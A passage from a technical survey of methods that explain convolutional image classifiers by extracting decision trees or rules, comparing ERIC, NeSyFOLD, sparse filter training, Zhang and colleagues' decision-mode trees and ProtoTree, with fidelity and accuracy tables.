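| Desert, driveway, forest | 90.2% | 81.6% | 8.6 | 50 | 31 | 171 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 83.6% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 44 | 32 | 176 |
| Desert, driveway, street | 93.3% | 76.1% | 17.2 | 44 | 34 | 183 |
| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 0.1 | 48 | 36 | 196 |
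| Desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 4.4 | 33 | 25 | 127 |
| Desert, highway, street | 86.2% | 78.7% | 7.5 | 42 | 36 | 194 |
| Driveway, forest, highway | 83.0% | 81.0% | 2.0 | 47 | 31 | 167 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 21.3 | 47 | 33 | 181 |
| Driveway, highway, street | 88.1% | 78.0% | 10.1 | 47 | 36 | 197 |
| Forest, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 15.5 | 56 | 34 | 185 |

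The average loss in accuracy is 9.5 points, and the four largest losses all come from sets that include streets. For driveways, forest roads and streets, the program and the network must disagree on at least 21.3% of test images. For desert roads, forest roads and highways, their test accuracies are almost equal. But on the training images the network gets 95.0% and the program 85.0%, so they disagree on at least 10% of the images the tree was fitted to.

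The programs use between 33 and 56 of the layer's 512 filters, which at least leaves a person with a short list to inspect. Townsend and colleagues named some of these filters by looking at the ten images that activate each one most. With the names filled in, one rule gives "street" if there is a crowd and no grass. Another gives "desert road" if there is grass and three different tree filters are off. Neither rule would work outside these three classes, which are the only ones the network had to distinguish.

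### What on-or-off coding discards

For images of the standard size, VGG16's last pooling step passes 25,088 numbers to the remaining layers. ERIC replaces these numbers with 512 on/off values, and each prediction uses at most six of them.

The norm discards position, so a response in the top left corner counts the same as one in the middle. The L1 norm also doesn't distinguish a strong response from a widespread one, so a filter that responds with 12 at one position gets the same norm as one that responds with 1 at twelve positions. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, would distinguish them, giving 12 and about 3.5, but it led to lower fidelity in Townsend and colleagues' preliminary tests.

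The threshold then removes most of the remaining information. With a threshold of 6, norms of 6.1 and 60 get the same binary value, while 5.9 gets the other one. An ordinary final layer adds up evidence, so a very strong response to one pattern can outweigh weak responses to several others. A tree that splits on binary values can reproduce this only by listing combinations of them.

On-or-off coding also changes what a node can mean. A filter is "on" when its response is above its average for this set of training images, which is not the same as its pattern being present. In a training set full of trees, a tree filter has a high average and may be off for an image with a few trees. Townsend and colleagues show a photograph of a forest road that both the network and the program mistook for a desert road, and they suggest the image had too few trees to switch the tree filters on. The rule that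 fired reads as "grass but no trees", which is wrong for this photograph even if the filters are named correctly.

Keeping the real values does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Lin and colleagues also leave a network's feature layers unchanged and fit a tree to the part that classifies, but their nodes compare real values with thresholds. For example, one node tests whether neuron 28's value is at most 46.5589. For a VGG16 with 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the tree's fidelity was 75%. The tree has so many nodes that it is hard to read as text, so their system, CNN2DT, draws the flow of images through it to show users where classes separate and where errors arise.

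### Which layer, and how many

Townsend and colleagues extracted programs from each of VGG16's last six convolutional layers. Accuracy and fidelity generally rose towards the end of the network. This is unsurprising, because a program extracted from an earlier layer has to replace more of the network's computation. Layer 10 did better than the trend, perhaps because, like layer 13, it feeds into a pooling step.

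ERIC can also chain layers together to explain the filters. For each filter in layer 13, it grows a tree that uses the switches in layer 12 to predict whether that filter is on, and it can continue down to layer 8. The program takes only the lowest layer's switches from the network and derives everything above them with rules, so a mistake in one layer becomes an input to the next. Accuracy fell as more layers were added, and the program grew exponentially, even with the stopping ratio raised to 0.1 to limit its size. If every filter had a single rule with five conditions, a reader who traced one answer back through three layers of rules would have 125 conditions to check.

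In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) avoided this build-up of errors by taking each layer's inputs from the network itself. They searched for "M-of-N" rules, which apply when at least M of N listed conditions hold. For the inner layers of small networks, they often found no rule that was both short and accurate. For the final layer of a network trained on MNIST, short rules matched the class units 98.7% of the time. This is well above the baseline of about 90%, which a rule that always answers "no" would reach because there are ten classes.

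They also altered 1,000 images so that the MNIST network misclassified all of them. The most complex rules, which had matched the network's final layer 99.6% of the time on ordinary images, classified 376 of the altered images correctly, so they disagreed with the network on at least those. High fidelity on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that a tree will reproduce the network's failures on unusual ones.

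### Rules with exceptions

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) keeps ERIC's switches but replaces the tree with a different rule learner. It uses the L2 norm and sets each filter's threshold at 0.6 times its mean norm plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. The resulting table goes to FOLD-SE-M, which learns rules of the form "birds fly, unless they are penguins".

For each class, the algorithm builds a rule by adding conditions that keep many images of that class and few of any other. If some wrong images remain, it swaps the roles of the right and wrong images and learns a rule for the wrong ones, which becomes an exception to the first rule. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. One setting limits the ratio of wrong to right images that a rule may cover before its exceptions apply. Another sets the minimum number of training images a rule must cover.

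The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies gives the answer. In the 2023 workshop version of *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar and colleagues give a full set for three kinds of road, which had 83% accuracy. Here it is in plain words, with their labels for the filters:

1. Forest road if trees2 is on and house4 is off, unless house3_building1 is on and trees3 is off.
2. Driveway if house5_building2 is on.
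3. Desert road if trees1 is off, unless house1 is on and ground1_road1 is off.
4. Forest road if trees3 is on and both trees2 and house2 are off.
5. Driveway if both house5_building2 and road2 are off.
6. Forest road if road2 is off.

The numbers distinguish filters that have the same name. When Rule 3 applies, trees2 or trees3 may still be on, so the rule does not mean "no trees".

The order of the rules matters just as much, and a reader who took them one at a time would miss that rule 6 can never apply. Padalkar and colleagues describe it as a catch for unusual forest roads, but an image reaches it only if rules 2 and 5 have both failed. If rule 2 has failed, house5_building2 is off. If rule 5 has then failed too, road2 is on, and rule 6 requires it to be off.

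The table compares the two methods. Each cell gives fidelity, then the number of conditions. The last column shows results with a form of sparse training added.

| Classes | Padalkar and colleagues' network, accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 89%, 52 | 93%, 28 | 93%, 12 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 82%, 118 | 85%, 49 | 87%, 16 |
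| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | not given, 127 | 94%, 26 | 92%, 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | not given, 176 | 83%, 60 | 82%, 23 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 65%, 171 | 67%, 131 | 70%, 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 39%, 208 | 46%, 131 | 49%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 626 | 75%, 418 | 85%, 99 |

NeSyFOLD's rule sets are clearly smaller, although the count makes them look slightly simpler than they are. A path in ERIC's tree includes all its conditions, whereas a rule in an ordered list also requires every rule above it to fail.

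The advantage in fidelity is less certain. Padalkar and colleagues report average fidelity of 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC, but ERIC's average leaves out the two road datasets, where NeSyFOLD did well on one and reasonably well on the other. On the five datasets that both averages include, NeSyFOLD averages 73% and ERIC 70%. ERIC's code is proprietary, so its results come from its own papers. Its networks for the road datasets were not pretrained on ImageNet, while NeSyFOLD's were. On desert roads, driveways and highways, NeSyFOLD's rules are about 4 points more accurate than ERIC's, but they are 10 points less accurate than their own network, while ERIC's are 8.6 points less accurate than theirs.

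Both methods perform worse as the number of classes grows. For ten kinds of room, the rules classify more than half of the images differently from the network, even when Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules only from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. In the workshop version, which lacks this restriction, fidelity was 23%.

The filters may still be useful for classes that the network did not learn. In the workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then wrote a rule by hand that labels an image "beach" if a sand filter and a water filter are both on. The rule accepted 690 of 1,000 beach photographs. They tested it only on beaches, so nobody knows how many lakes with sandy shores it would also accept.

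### Training filters to be sparse

Rule sets grow long partly because many filters respond to nearly the same thing. Grouping these filters can shorten the rules without retraining the network. *NeSyFOLD-G*, described in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024), treats filters with similar feature maps as a single on/off feature. In the workshop paper, grouping reduced the rules for bathrooms and bedrooms from 28 conditions to 11 and left fidelity at 93%.

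The sparse training in the table goes further and changes the network. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, keep a running total of each filter's activation on each class. The $K$ filters with the highest totals form the class's elite, and the training loss penalises all the others when they respond to an image of that class. The penalty on filter $j$ is its activation multiplied by

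$$\frac{D_j}{D_{(K)}}$$

where $D_j$ is its total for the class and $D_{(K)}$ is the total of the lowest-ranked elite filter. Filters just outside the elite therefore get the largest weight, which is sensible, since they are the likeliest duplicates.

On images of forest roads, highways and streets, this reduced the number of filters in the extracted tree from 44 to 12 and the number of rules from 56 to 36. Fidelity rose from 82.35% to 89.87%, and the network became slightly more accurate. On images of six kinds of animal, fidelity rose from 57.68% to 72.69%. But like neural-backed trees trained with the special loss, these trees describe the retrained network rather than the original.

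Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, argue that the main cause of lost accuracy is the conversion to switches after training. They therefore make the filters behave like switches during training:

- Each class gets $K$ filters of its own, 5 for most of the small image sets and 20 for the large ones.
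- For each image, the method subtracts every filter's threshold from its norm and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.
- An extra loss pushes this value towards 1 for the filters that belong to the image's class and towards 0 for all others.

Averaged over the same seven image sets, the rules reached 87% accuracy with 17 conditions, while NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp reached 78% with 36. The networks themselves reached 90%. These results support the argument about switches, though the new loss also changes what the filters detect.

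The best results came from assigning filters to classes at random before training. Choosing the filters that already responded most to each class did slightly worse, and choosing them after 50 rounds of ordinary training did much worse, at 77%. What a filter detected beforehand hardly matters, because the loss turns it into a detector for its class. The bathroom filter responds to toilets and sinks, but training pushed it to be on for every bathroom and off for everything else. A rule that predicts "bathroom" when this filter is on is therefore nearly circular, even if the filter is labeled "toilet".

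In one variant, Padalkar and colleagues dropped the ordinary classification loss. The network's accuracy on the 43 traffic signs was only 3%, but the rules built on its filters reached 90%. Such rules classify well but don't explain the network's predictions. Average fidelity for this variant was 24%.

### Threshold, depth and training target

The three thresholds differ in how high a norm must be for a filter to count as "on". For the norms 2, 4, 6 and 12, ERIC's threshold is 6, NeSyFOLD's formula gives about 6.2, and Kasioumis and colleagues' formula, the mean plus one standard deviation, gives about 9.7. If a new image produces a norm of 8, the filter is "on" under the first two and "off" under the third. Odense and d'Avila Garcez instead choose each threshold by how informative it is about the output. That should lose less information, but the same filter can then have a different threshold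 in every rule that uses it, so a single name for the filter no longer has a fixed meaning.

Greater depth raises fidelity but makes the tree harder to read. Townsend and colleagues found that accuracy, fidelity and program size all increased from depth 1 to depth 5. Kasioumis and colleagues used pruning to set the depth, which came to about 6 for three kinds of road. Deeper trees are also more likely to overfit the training images, so fidelity needs to be measured on images that were not used to fit the tree.

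What the tree models depends on its training target. ERIC and Elite BackProp fit their trees to the network's answers. NeSyFOLD appears to use the true classes, because its rules reached 90% accuracy with a network that was right 3% of the time, and rules fitted to that network's answers could not have done so. For an accurate network, the two targets differ only on the few images it misclassifies, and a tree can learn to repeat those mistakes only if it is fitted to the network's answers.

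Even then, the training images may include few of the network's mistakes for the tree to learn from. ERIC's network for desert roads, driveways and streets classified 99.6% of its training images correctly, but only 93.3% of test images. A builder who wants to explain errors would do better to fit the tree to images that the network did not train on. These images need no labels, since the network's predictions are the tree's targets.

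### Other features in place of filters

Single filters are convenient, but a pattern may involve several of them, and one filter may respond to several patterns. Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr (2021), in *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs*, look for patterns in the whole layer and build a new tree for each image they want to explain. Their method, ACDTE, works in four steps:

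1. Find the 100 images in a collection that are closest to the given image in the network's activations.
2. Cut these images into segments and cluster the segments by their activations, so that pieces of sea, for example, end up together.
3. Train a small yes/no classifier on the activations for each cluster.
4. Describe each of the 100 images by these yes/no answers and fit a tree to the network's predictions for them.

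The decision tree for one photograph of a coast predicts "coast" because mountain and sea are both present. ACDTE also looks for the path to a different class that requires the fewest changes. In this example, the prediction would be "snowy mountain" if the photograph had trees but no sea.

At depth 10, the trees had an average fidelity of 0.87, measured by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. But Elshawi and colleagues measured it on the same 100 images they used to fit each tree, and a tree of that depth can have more than a thousand leaves. A more useful figure is how often the tree's prediction matched the network's on the image being explained, which was 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the explanation leads to a class that the network didn't predict. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and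 Miller, 2022) likewise fits a tree to concepts extracted by another explanation method.

More recent work considers sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews them as a way to separate the unrelated patterns that a single neuron often responds to. In 2025, Padalkar and colleagues proposed using them to extend rule extraction to vision transformers, which have no filters of the usual kind.

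Padalkar and Gupta (2025) addressed the transformer problem in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*. They trained sparse features, converted them to on/off values and passed them to FOLD-SE-M. The resulting rules were 5.14% more accurate than the standard transformer. The rules replace the transformer's final decision step, so they are part of a new model rather than a description of the original. Part of the training loss uses class labels to group images, so the features may drift towards detecting classes, as the assigned filters did. A closer successor to ERIC would fit a tree to the sparse autoencoder features of an unchanged convolutional network, but no one seems to have published such a method.

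## Training filters to stand for object parts and sorting predictions by their reasons

In a method posted in 2018 and revised in 2019, Zhang and colleagues train a network's top filters to respond to single object parts before building a tree. The tree takes predictions the network has already made and sorts them by their reasons, from general ones near the root to the reason for a single image at each leaf. Each reason is a list of weights showing how much each filter mattered to the score. Zhang and Zhu point out that the tree is not meant to classify images.

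### Pushing each filter towards one place

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) introduced the training method, which adds a penalty called the *filter loss* for every filter in the top convolutional layers. Instead of part annotations, it relies on the assumption that a part such as a head appears once in a picture of an animal, while a texture such as fur appears in many places.

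For a feature map of $n$ by $n$ positions, the method uses $n^2$ templates, one for each place where the part could be. The template centred on position $\mu$ has the value

$$t_{ij} = \tau \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{d}{n},\ -1\right)$$

at position $(i,j)$, where $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from there to $\mu$, $\tau$ is a small positive constant and $\beta$ is 4. On a map of 14 by 14 positions, the template is positive up to three steps from its centre and reaches its lowest value, $-\tau$, at seven steps. One further template is $-\tau$ everywhere and represents an image without the part.

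The fit between a map and a template is the sum of their products, position by position. A filter that responds with 10 at a single position gets a fit of $10\tau$ with the template centred there. If it responds with 5 at two positions ten steps apart, the template centred on either one gives $5\tau - 5\tau = 0$. The method turns these fits into probabilities $p(x \mid T)$ of a map $x$ given a template $T$, and the loss is

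$$\mathrm{Loss}_f = -\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T) \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

The loss is the negative of the mutual information between feature maps and part locations, which measures how well one can infer the location from the map. Lowering the loss reduces uncertainty about whether the map indicates that the part is present and about where the part is. During training, each filter belongs to the category whose images activate it most. The loss treats the part as present in images of that category and absent from all others.

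The modified layer also contains a mask, which multiplies each map by the template centred on the map's strongest position and sets negative results to zero. On a 14-by-14 map, the mask removes every value more than three steps from the peak, both during training and afterwards.

Any pattern that appears once in most pictures of a category and rarely elsewhere will satisfy the loss, whether or not it is a part such as a head or wing. The loss also trains a bird classifier's "head" filter to ignore the heads of dogs, so "bird head" would be a more accurate name. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how well a threshold on a single filter's strongest activation could tell birds from random images. In VGG-16, the average accuracy was 82.4% for filters trained with this loss and 72.1% for ordinary filters. If a filter already detects birds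 to some extent, using it to explain the answer "bird" is partly circular.

### Whether the trained filters respond to parts

In the 2017 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the image region that strongly activates a filter with annotated parts of six kinds of animal. A filter matched a part if the two regions overlapped by more than a fifth of the total area they covered. On average, a VGG-16 filter matched its best part on 77.0% of images after the special training, compared with 49.5% in an ordinary network. The improvement is clear, but the test is lenient, because two regions of equal size pass if they share just over a third of their area, and the annotated parts are large. A bird's "torso", for example, includes its neck and wings.

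How much of the improvement comes from the filter loss is less clear. The 2019 paper also measures how much the distance between a filter's peak and a landmark, such as the head, varies from image to image. The results for the top layer of VGG-16, as a fraction of the image's diagonal, were:

| Network | Variation in distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 0.139 |
| With one more ordinary layer | 0.125 |
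| With the mask but not the filter loss | 0.094 |
| With the mask and the filter loss | 0.096 |

The other three networks tested showed the same pattern. In the top layer, which the tree uses, the mask therefore seems to account for nearly all of the improvement on this measure. The filter loss does concentrate the filters' raw responses. Before masking, 57% of activation fell within the mask's area with the loss and 37% without it. In the layer below, the loss also reduced the variation in distance from 0.134 to 0.126.

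Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that no mechanism gives the filters explicit meanings. Many filters come to represent regions without a common name, such as the area where the torso meets the tail. When the researchers named filters by hand, they labeled 37% of a bird classifier's filters "torso", 21% "neck" and 19% "head". In a cat classifier, they labeled 56% "eye" and 33% "nose & mouth".

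### Reading a reason from the gradient

After the top convolutional layer, these networks have several fully connected layers, in which every unit combines all the outputs of the layer before. Between them, the network sets negative values to zero. For any one image, each unit therefore either passes its value on or outputs zero, and once we know which units are on, the rest of the computation is a weighted sum:

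$$y = \sum_{h,w,d} g^{(h,w,d)}\, x^{(h,w,d)} + b$$

Here $y$ is the class's logit, $x^{(h,w,d)}$ is the activation of filter $d$ at position $(h,w)$, and $b$ is the remainder. The weight $g^{(h,w,d)}$ is the gradient, the rate at which $y$ changes with respect to $x^{(h,w,d)}$.

The weights differ between images because different units are on. Suppose a network computes a score from a head activation $a$ and a feet activation $c$ as

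$$y = \max(0,\ 2a - c) + 0.5a$$

With $a = 1$ and $c = 1$, the first term is positive, so the weights are 2.5 for the head and −1 for the feet. With $a = 1$ and $c = 3$, the first term is zero, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.

Zhang and colleagues then simplify the sum so that each filter has one activation and one weight. They add up the filter's activations over all positions, average its gradients over all positions, and rescale both by the filter's usual activation. The result is

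$$y \approx \mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b$$

with one entry per filter in $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{x}$. They also scale $\mathbf{g}$ to length 1, and divide $y$ and $b$ by the same factor.

Unlike the original sum, this version isn't exact for the given image. Zhang and colleagues justify it by saying that each filter has only one peak. But if so, the filter's true contribution depends on the gradient at that peak, and the later layers can weight that position differently from the others. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), from the same laboratory, call such weights rough and inaccurate, and use them only to guide the early training of a separate explanation model.

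### Merging similar reasons

Each category gets its own tree. At first, every training image of the category is a leaf directly under the root, and its weights $\mathbf{g}_i$ are the reason for its prediction. The algorithm then merges the root's children two at a time, placing each pair under a new parent node.

A merged node holds a *decision mode*, a reason shared by the predictions on a group of images. It predicts the score of image $i$ as

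$$h(\mathbf{x}_i) = (\boldsymbol{\alpha} \circ \bar{\mathbf{g}})^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i + b$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The vector $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ has length 1 and points in the direction most similar to the weights of all the images in the group, which is simply the direction of their sum. If two images have weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) for a head filter and a wing filter, the shared weights are about (0.71, 0.71). The vector $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ contains only zeros and ones, and selects the filters that the node keeps. The algorithm chooses $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and $b$ to minimise

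$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(h(\mathbf{x}_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \boldsymbol{\alpha} \rVert_1$$

for a group of $N$ images. The last term is a penalty on the number of filters kept, so the node drops filters that hardly affect the scores.

To decide what to merge, the algorithm computes

$$\log E = \sum_i \log P(\mathbf{x}_i) - \sum_i \log Q(\mathbf{x}_i) - \beta\,|V|$$

where the sums run over images of the category and $|V|$ is the number of the root's children. $P(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is higher when the current tree gives image $i$ a high score relative to all training images, including those of other things. $Q$ is the same quantity for the initial tree, so it stays constant. In this formula $\beta$ is 1, and every merge removes one child, so a merge is worthwhile if it lowers the sum of the $\log P$ terms by less than 1. At each step the algorithm picks the pair with the largest gain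 per image, and it stops when no merge brings a gain.

Explaining a new prediction requires the gradient from the network's own computation. Hard routing starts at the root and repeatedly selects the child whose weights are closest in direction to the image's weights. Each node groups images for which the network weighted its filters in similar proportions, rather than testing for a part such as a head or a wing. Object parts enter the explanation only when someone names the filters.

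### From filters to named parts

Zhang and colleagues named the filters by hand for one image set. For the other two, they found the image region that each filter responds to and named the filter after the nearest annotated landmark, judged over all images of the category. On CUB, the only possible names were breast, forehead, nape and tail.

The nearest-landmark rule gives every filter a name, whether or not the name fits. On CUB, a wing filter has to take one of the four landmark names, and a filter that responds to the branch under a bird might be labeled "tail". These post-hoc labels only determine which filters' contributions are added together.

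A filter's contribution is its weight multiplied by its activation. Suppose a node keeps two head filters and one feet filter:

| Filter | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Head 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Feet | −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The head contributes 1.5 in total and the feet −0.3. For their charts, Zhang and colleagues divide each part's absolute contribution by the sum of the absolute contributions, which gives the head 1.5/1.8, or 83%, and the feet 17%. The chart doesn't show that the feet lowered the score. Contributions from filters with the same name can also cancel out. If Head 2 contributed −1.2, the head's share would be zero, although both filters mattered. The chart also leaves out the offset $b$.

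### How closely the tree matches the network

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet and three VGG networks. They trained each network to tell one category from random images. The categories came from three image sets with annotated parts: 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet's detection set, six from PASCAL-Part, and a single "bird" category combining all of CUB's species.

They evaluated the tree layer by layer, with the root's children as the second layer. The main measure, which we'll call the match, compares each filter's contribution according to a node with its contribution according to the image's own gradient. A filter's match is 0.5 if the node gives it half the contribution that the gradient does, and 0 if the signs differ. The table shows the averages for VGG-16 on the 30 kinds of animal. The score error is the average gap between the tree's score and the network's, as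 a fraction of the highest score.

| Layer of the tree | Nodes | Match | Score error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 0.052 | 94.4% |
| 5th | 31.6 | 0.30 | 0.064 | 89.0% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 0.063 | 88.7% |
| 50th | 236.5 | 0.52 | 0.049 | 88.6% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 0.034 | 88.7% |
| Leaves | one per training image | 1.00 | 0 | 87.8% |

The network's own accuracy was 96.7%. The second layer of the tree has four or five decision modes, which a person can read, but they match the network's reasons poorly. The leaves match those reasons exactly, but each describes only one image. No layer is both easy to read and a close match to the network's reasons, and there are already about 400 nodes to read when the match reaches 0.65.

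The pattern was similar for the other networks and image sets:

| Network | Image set | Match, 2nd layer | Match, 100th layer | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, 2nd layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PASCAL-Part | 0.22 | 0.67 | 95.4% | 94.2% |
| VGG-16 | CUB | 0.21 | 0.37 | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| VGG-M | PASCAL-Part | 0.35 | 0.78 | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| VGG-M | CUB | 0.44 | 0.63 | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| VGG-S | PASCAL-Part | 0.33 | 0.80 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
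| VGG-S | CUB | 0.40 | 0.52 | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| AlexNet | PASCAL-Part | 0.37 | 0.82 | 93.9% | 90.7% |
| AlexNet | CUB | 0.47 | 0.66 | 95.4% | 94.9% |

For VGG-16 on CUB, even 430 nodes in the tree's 100th layer gave a match of 0.37. The network's reasons seem to vary almost from bird to bird, so it probably doesn't have just a handful of decision modes for the tree to find. But some of the mismatch comes from filters that the nodes omit by design.

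The score errors near the root are small even though the match is poor. This is possible because many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same score, and the algorithm fits each node's filters and offset to the scores. A close score is therefore weak evidence that a node gives the right reason.

Accuracy falls towards the leaves, even though the leaves perfectly reproduce the network's scores for images of the category. Zhang and colleagues explain that the decision modes describe only objects of the category, not other images, so the tree can give a random image too high a score. For VGG-M, the second layer was more accurate than the network itself. Accuracy matters less here because the tree doesn't have to classify images.

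### What the "ground truth" measures

The contributions that Zhang and colleagues call the "ground truth" in the match measure are the image's averaged gradient multiplied by its activations. A leaf's weights are that same gradient, so its match of 1.00 holds by construction. For any single filter, the activation cancels out, and the comparison is between the node's weight and the image's gradient. The match therefore measures how much detail the merging loses, but not whether the gradient was a good account of the network's reasons.

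Gradients can miss a reason entirely. In the example with the head and the feet, the feet have a weight of 0 when $a = 1$ and $c = 3$, so their contribution is 0. But the score is 0.5 with the feet and would be 2.5 without them, because the feet switch off the first term. Even a leaf with a perfect match would give the feet no share.

The perfect match also applies only to images that have their own leaf. A new image has to use a training image's leaf, and the result for the leaves doesn't measure how well that would work.

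A second test depends less on the gradient. For each part, Zhang and colleagues set the activations of its filters to zero, ran the rest of the network and took the drop in score as the true contribution. In the example, this would correctly give the feet −2. They report errors as a fraction of the average score, for birds from CUB:

| Layer of the tree | Breast | Forehead | Nape | Tail | Average |
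|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 10th | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 100th | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

These errors are surprisingly small given how poorly single filters match, probably because errors in individual filters partly cancel when the method adds up the filters' figures for each part. If so, the totals for parts are more reliable than the figures for single filters. But the printed formula averages the differences without taking absolute values, so overestimates on some images could also cancel underestimates on others.

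Removing the "tail" filters shows how those filters affect the score, whether or not they respond to tails. Testing the effect of the tail itself would require changing the photograph, for example by covering the tail, and checking how both the filters' responses and the score change.

### Limits on networks and classes

The method cannot explain an existing network without changing it. The builder has to modify the top convolutional layer, add another above it, reset all the fully connected layers and retrain. In the 2017 paper, these changes lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 98.66% to 95.39% when each network had to recognize a single animal from PASCAL-Part. Accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% when one network had to distinguish all six animals, but the tests of the tree used only single-category networks. Even after retraining, only the top filters become interpretable, and the features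 in all the other layers remain opaque, as Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) point out in *FICNN*.

Zhang and colleagues also state that the filter loss is incompatible with skip connections, the shortcuts in residual networks such as ResNet18 that carry earlier feature maps past later layers. With these shortcuts, a single map can contain the patterns of several filters. The claim seems too strong, because Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained two such networks with the filter loss in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. On PASCAL-Part, accuracy fell from 97.77% to 93.30% for ResNet18 and from 98.29% to 96.55% for DenseNet-121. Nobody appears to have built the tree on a network with skip connections.

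Each tree explains the score of one category, so a network with 200 classes would need 200 trees. The tree for "cat" explains the cat score but not why the network preferred "cat" to "dog". The network would also run out of filters, because the loss reserves each filter for one category. The loss also assumes one object per image and penalises filters that detect repeating textures. It penalises a stripe filter because a zebra's stripes repeat across its body, even though stripes may be the best evidence for "zebra".

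### Later work on part filters

Shen and colleagues, who share a corresponding author with the tree paper, found that the filter loss produces filters for small, "ball-like" areas that together cover little of the object, probably because the templates reward activation only within a few steps of a peak. They replaced the templates with a loss that sorts filters into groups, making feature maps similar within each group and different between groups. A group can then represent a region of any shape, including background such as the sky.

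The consistency test measured how reliably each filter's region falls on the same annotated part. When the filters covered equal amounts of the image, the new filters were more consistent than those trained with the filter loss. VGG-16 also kept more of its accuracy with the new filters, at 97.12% compared with 95.39%. Ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than randomly shuffled feature maps, which supports training filters before naming them. With sky filters, a tree could show that the network recognised a bird partly by the sky, but the nearest-landmark rule would hide this by naming the filter after a body part.

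Some of the lost accuracy seems avoidable. *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) retrained Shen and colleagues' network, weighting each training image according to how consistent its explanations were. In one comparison, this improved accuracy by 7.2%.

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, train each filter to respond to one or a few classes instead of an object part. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PICNN*, also tie filters to classes. They object that filters trained for parts still need a separate method to link them to concepts, and that trees like Zhang and colleagues' may not capture what the network computes. Class filters don't need to be named after training because training fixes their names, but they lead to the same circular explanations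 as Padalkar and colleagues' class-assigned filters.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) still presents filter training as one of two main perspectives on image networks that explain themselves. But no one seems to have rebuilt the tree with the newer filters. Doing so could help show whether the poor match near the root comes from the filters or from merging dissimilar reasons.

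## Learning a tree whose nodes are image patches

A tree fitted to filters or decision modes only describes a network that would make the same predictions without it. In ProtoTree, which Nauta and colleagues posted in 2020 and presented at a computer vision conference in 2021, the tree itself predicts the class. Each node has a learned vector, its *prototype*, which people see as a patch from a training photograph instead of a name. They have to work out what the patch represents, and later checks found that it can show the wrong part of the photograph.

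### How a node compares patches

ProtoTree starts from a convolutional network pretrained on other photographs. Nauta and colleagues used ResNet50, a common 50-layer network, without its final pooling and classification layers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the network's last feature maps have 7 by 7 positions. For the birds in CUB, an added layer reduces the 2,048 maps to 256, so each of the 49 positions holds a vector of 256 numbers, which the tree uses as a patch.

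The builder chooses a height $h$, which gives a full binary tree with $2^h - 1$ inner nodes and $2^h$ leaves. Inner node $n$ holds a prototype $p_n$ of the same length as a patch vector. It finds the distance to the nearest patch,

$$d_n = \min_{i,j} \lVert z_{ij} - p_n \rVert$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the vector at position $(i,j)$, and sends the image to the right with probability

$$p_{\text{right}} = \exp(-d_n)$$

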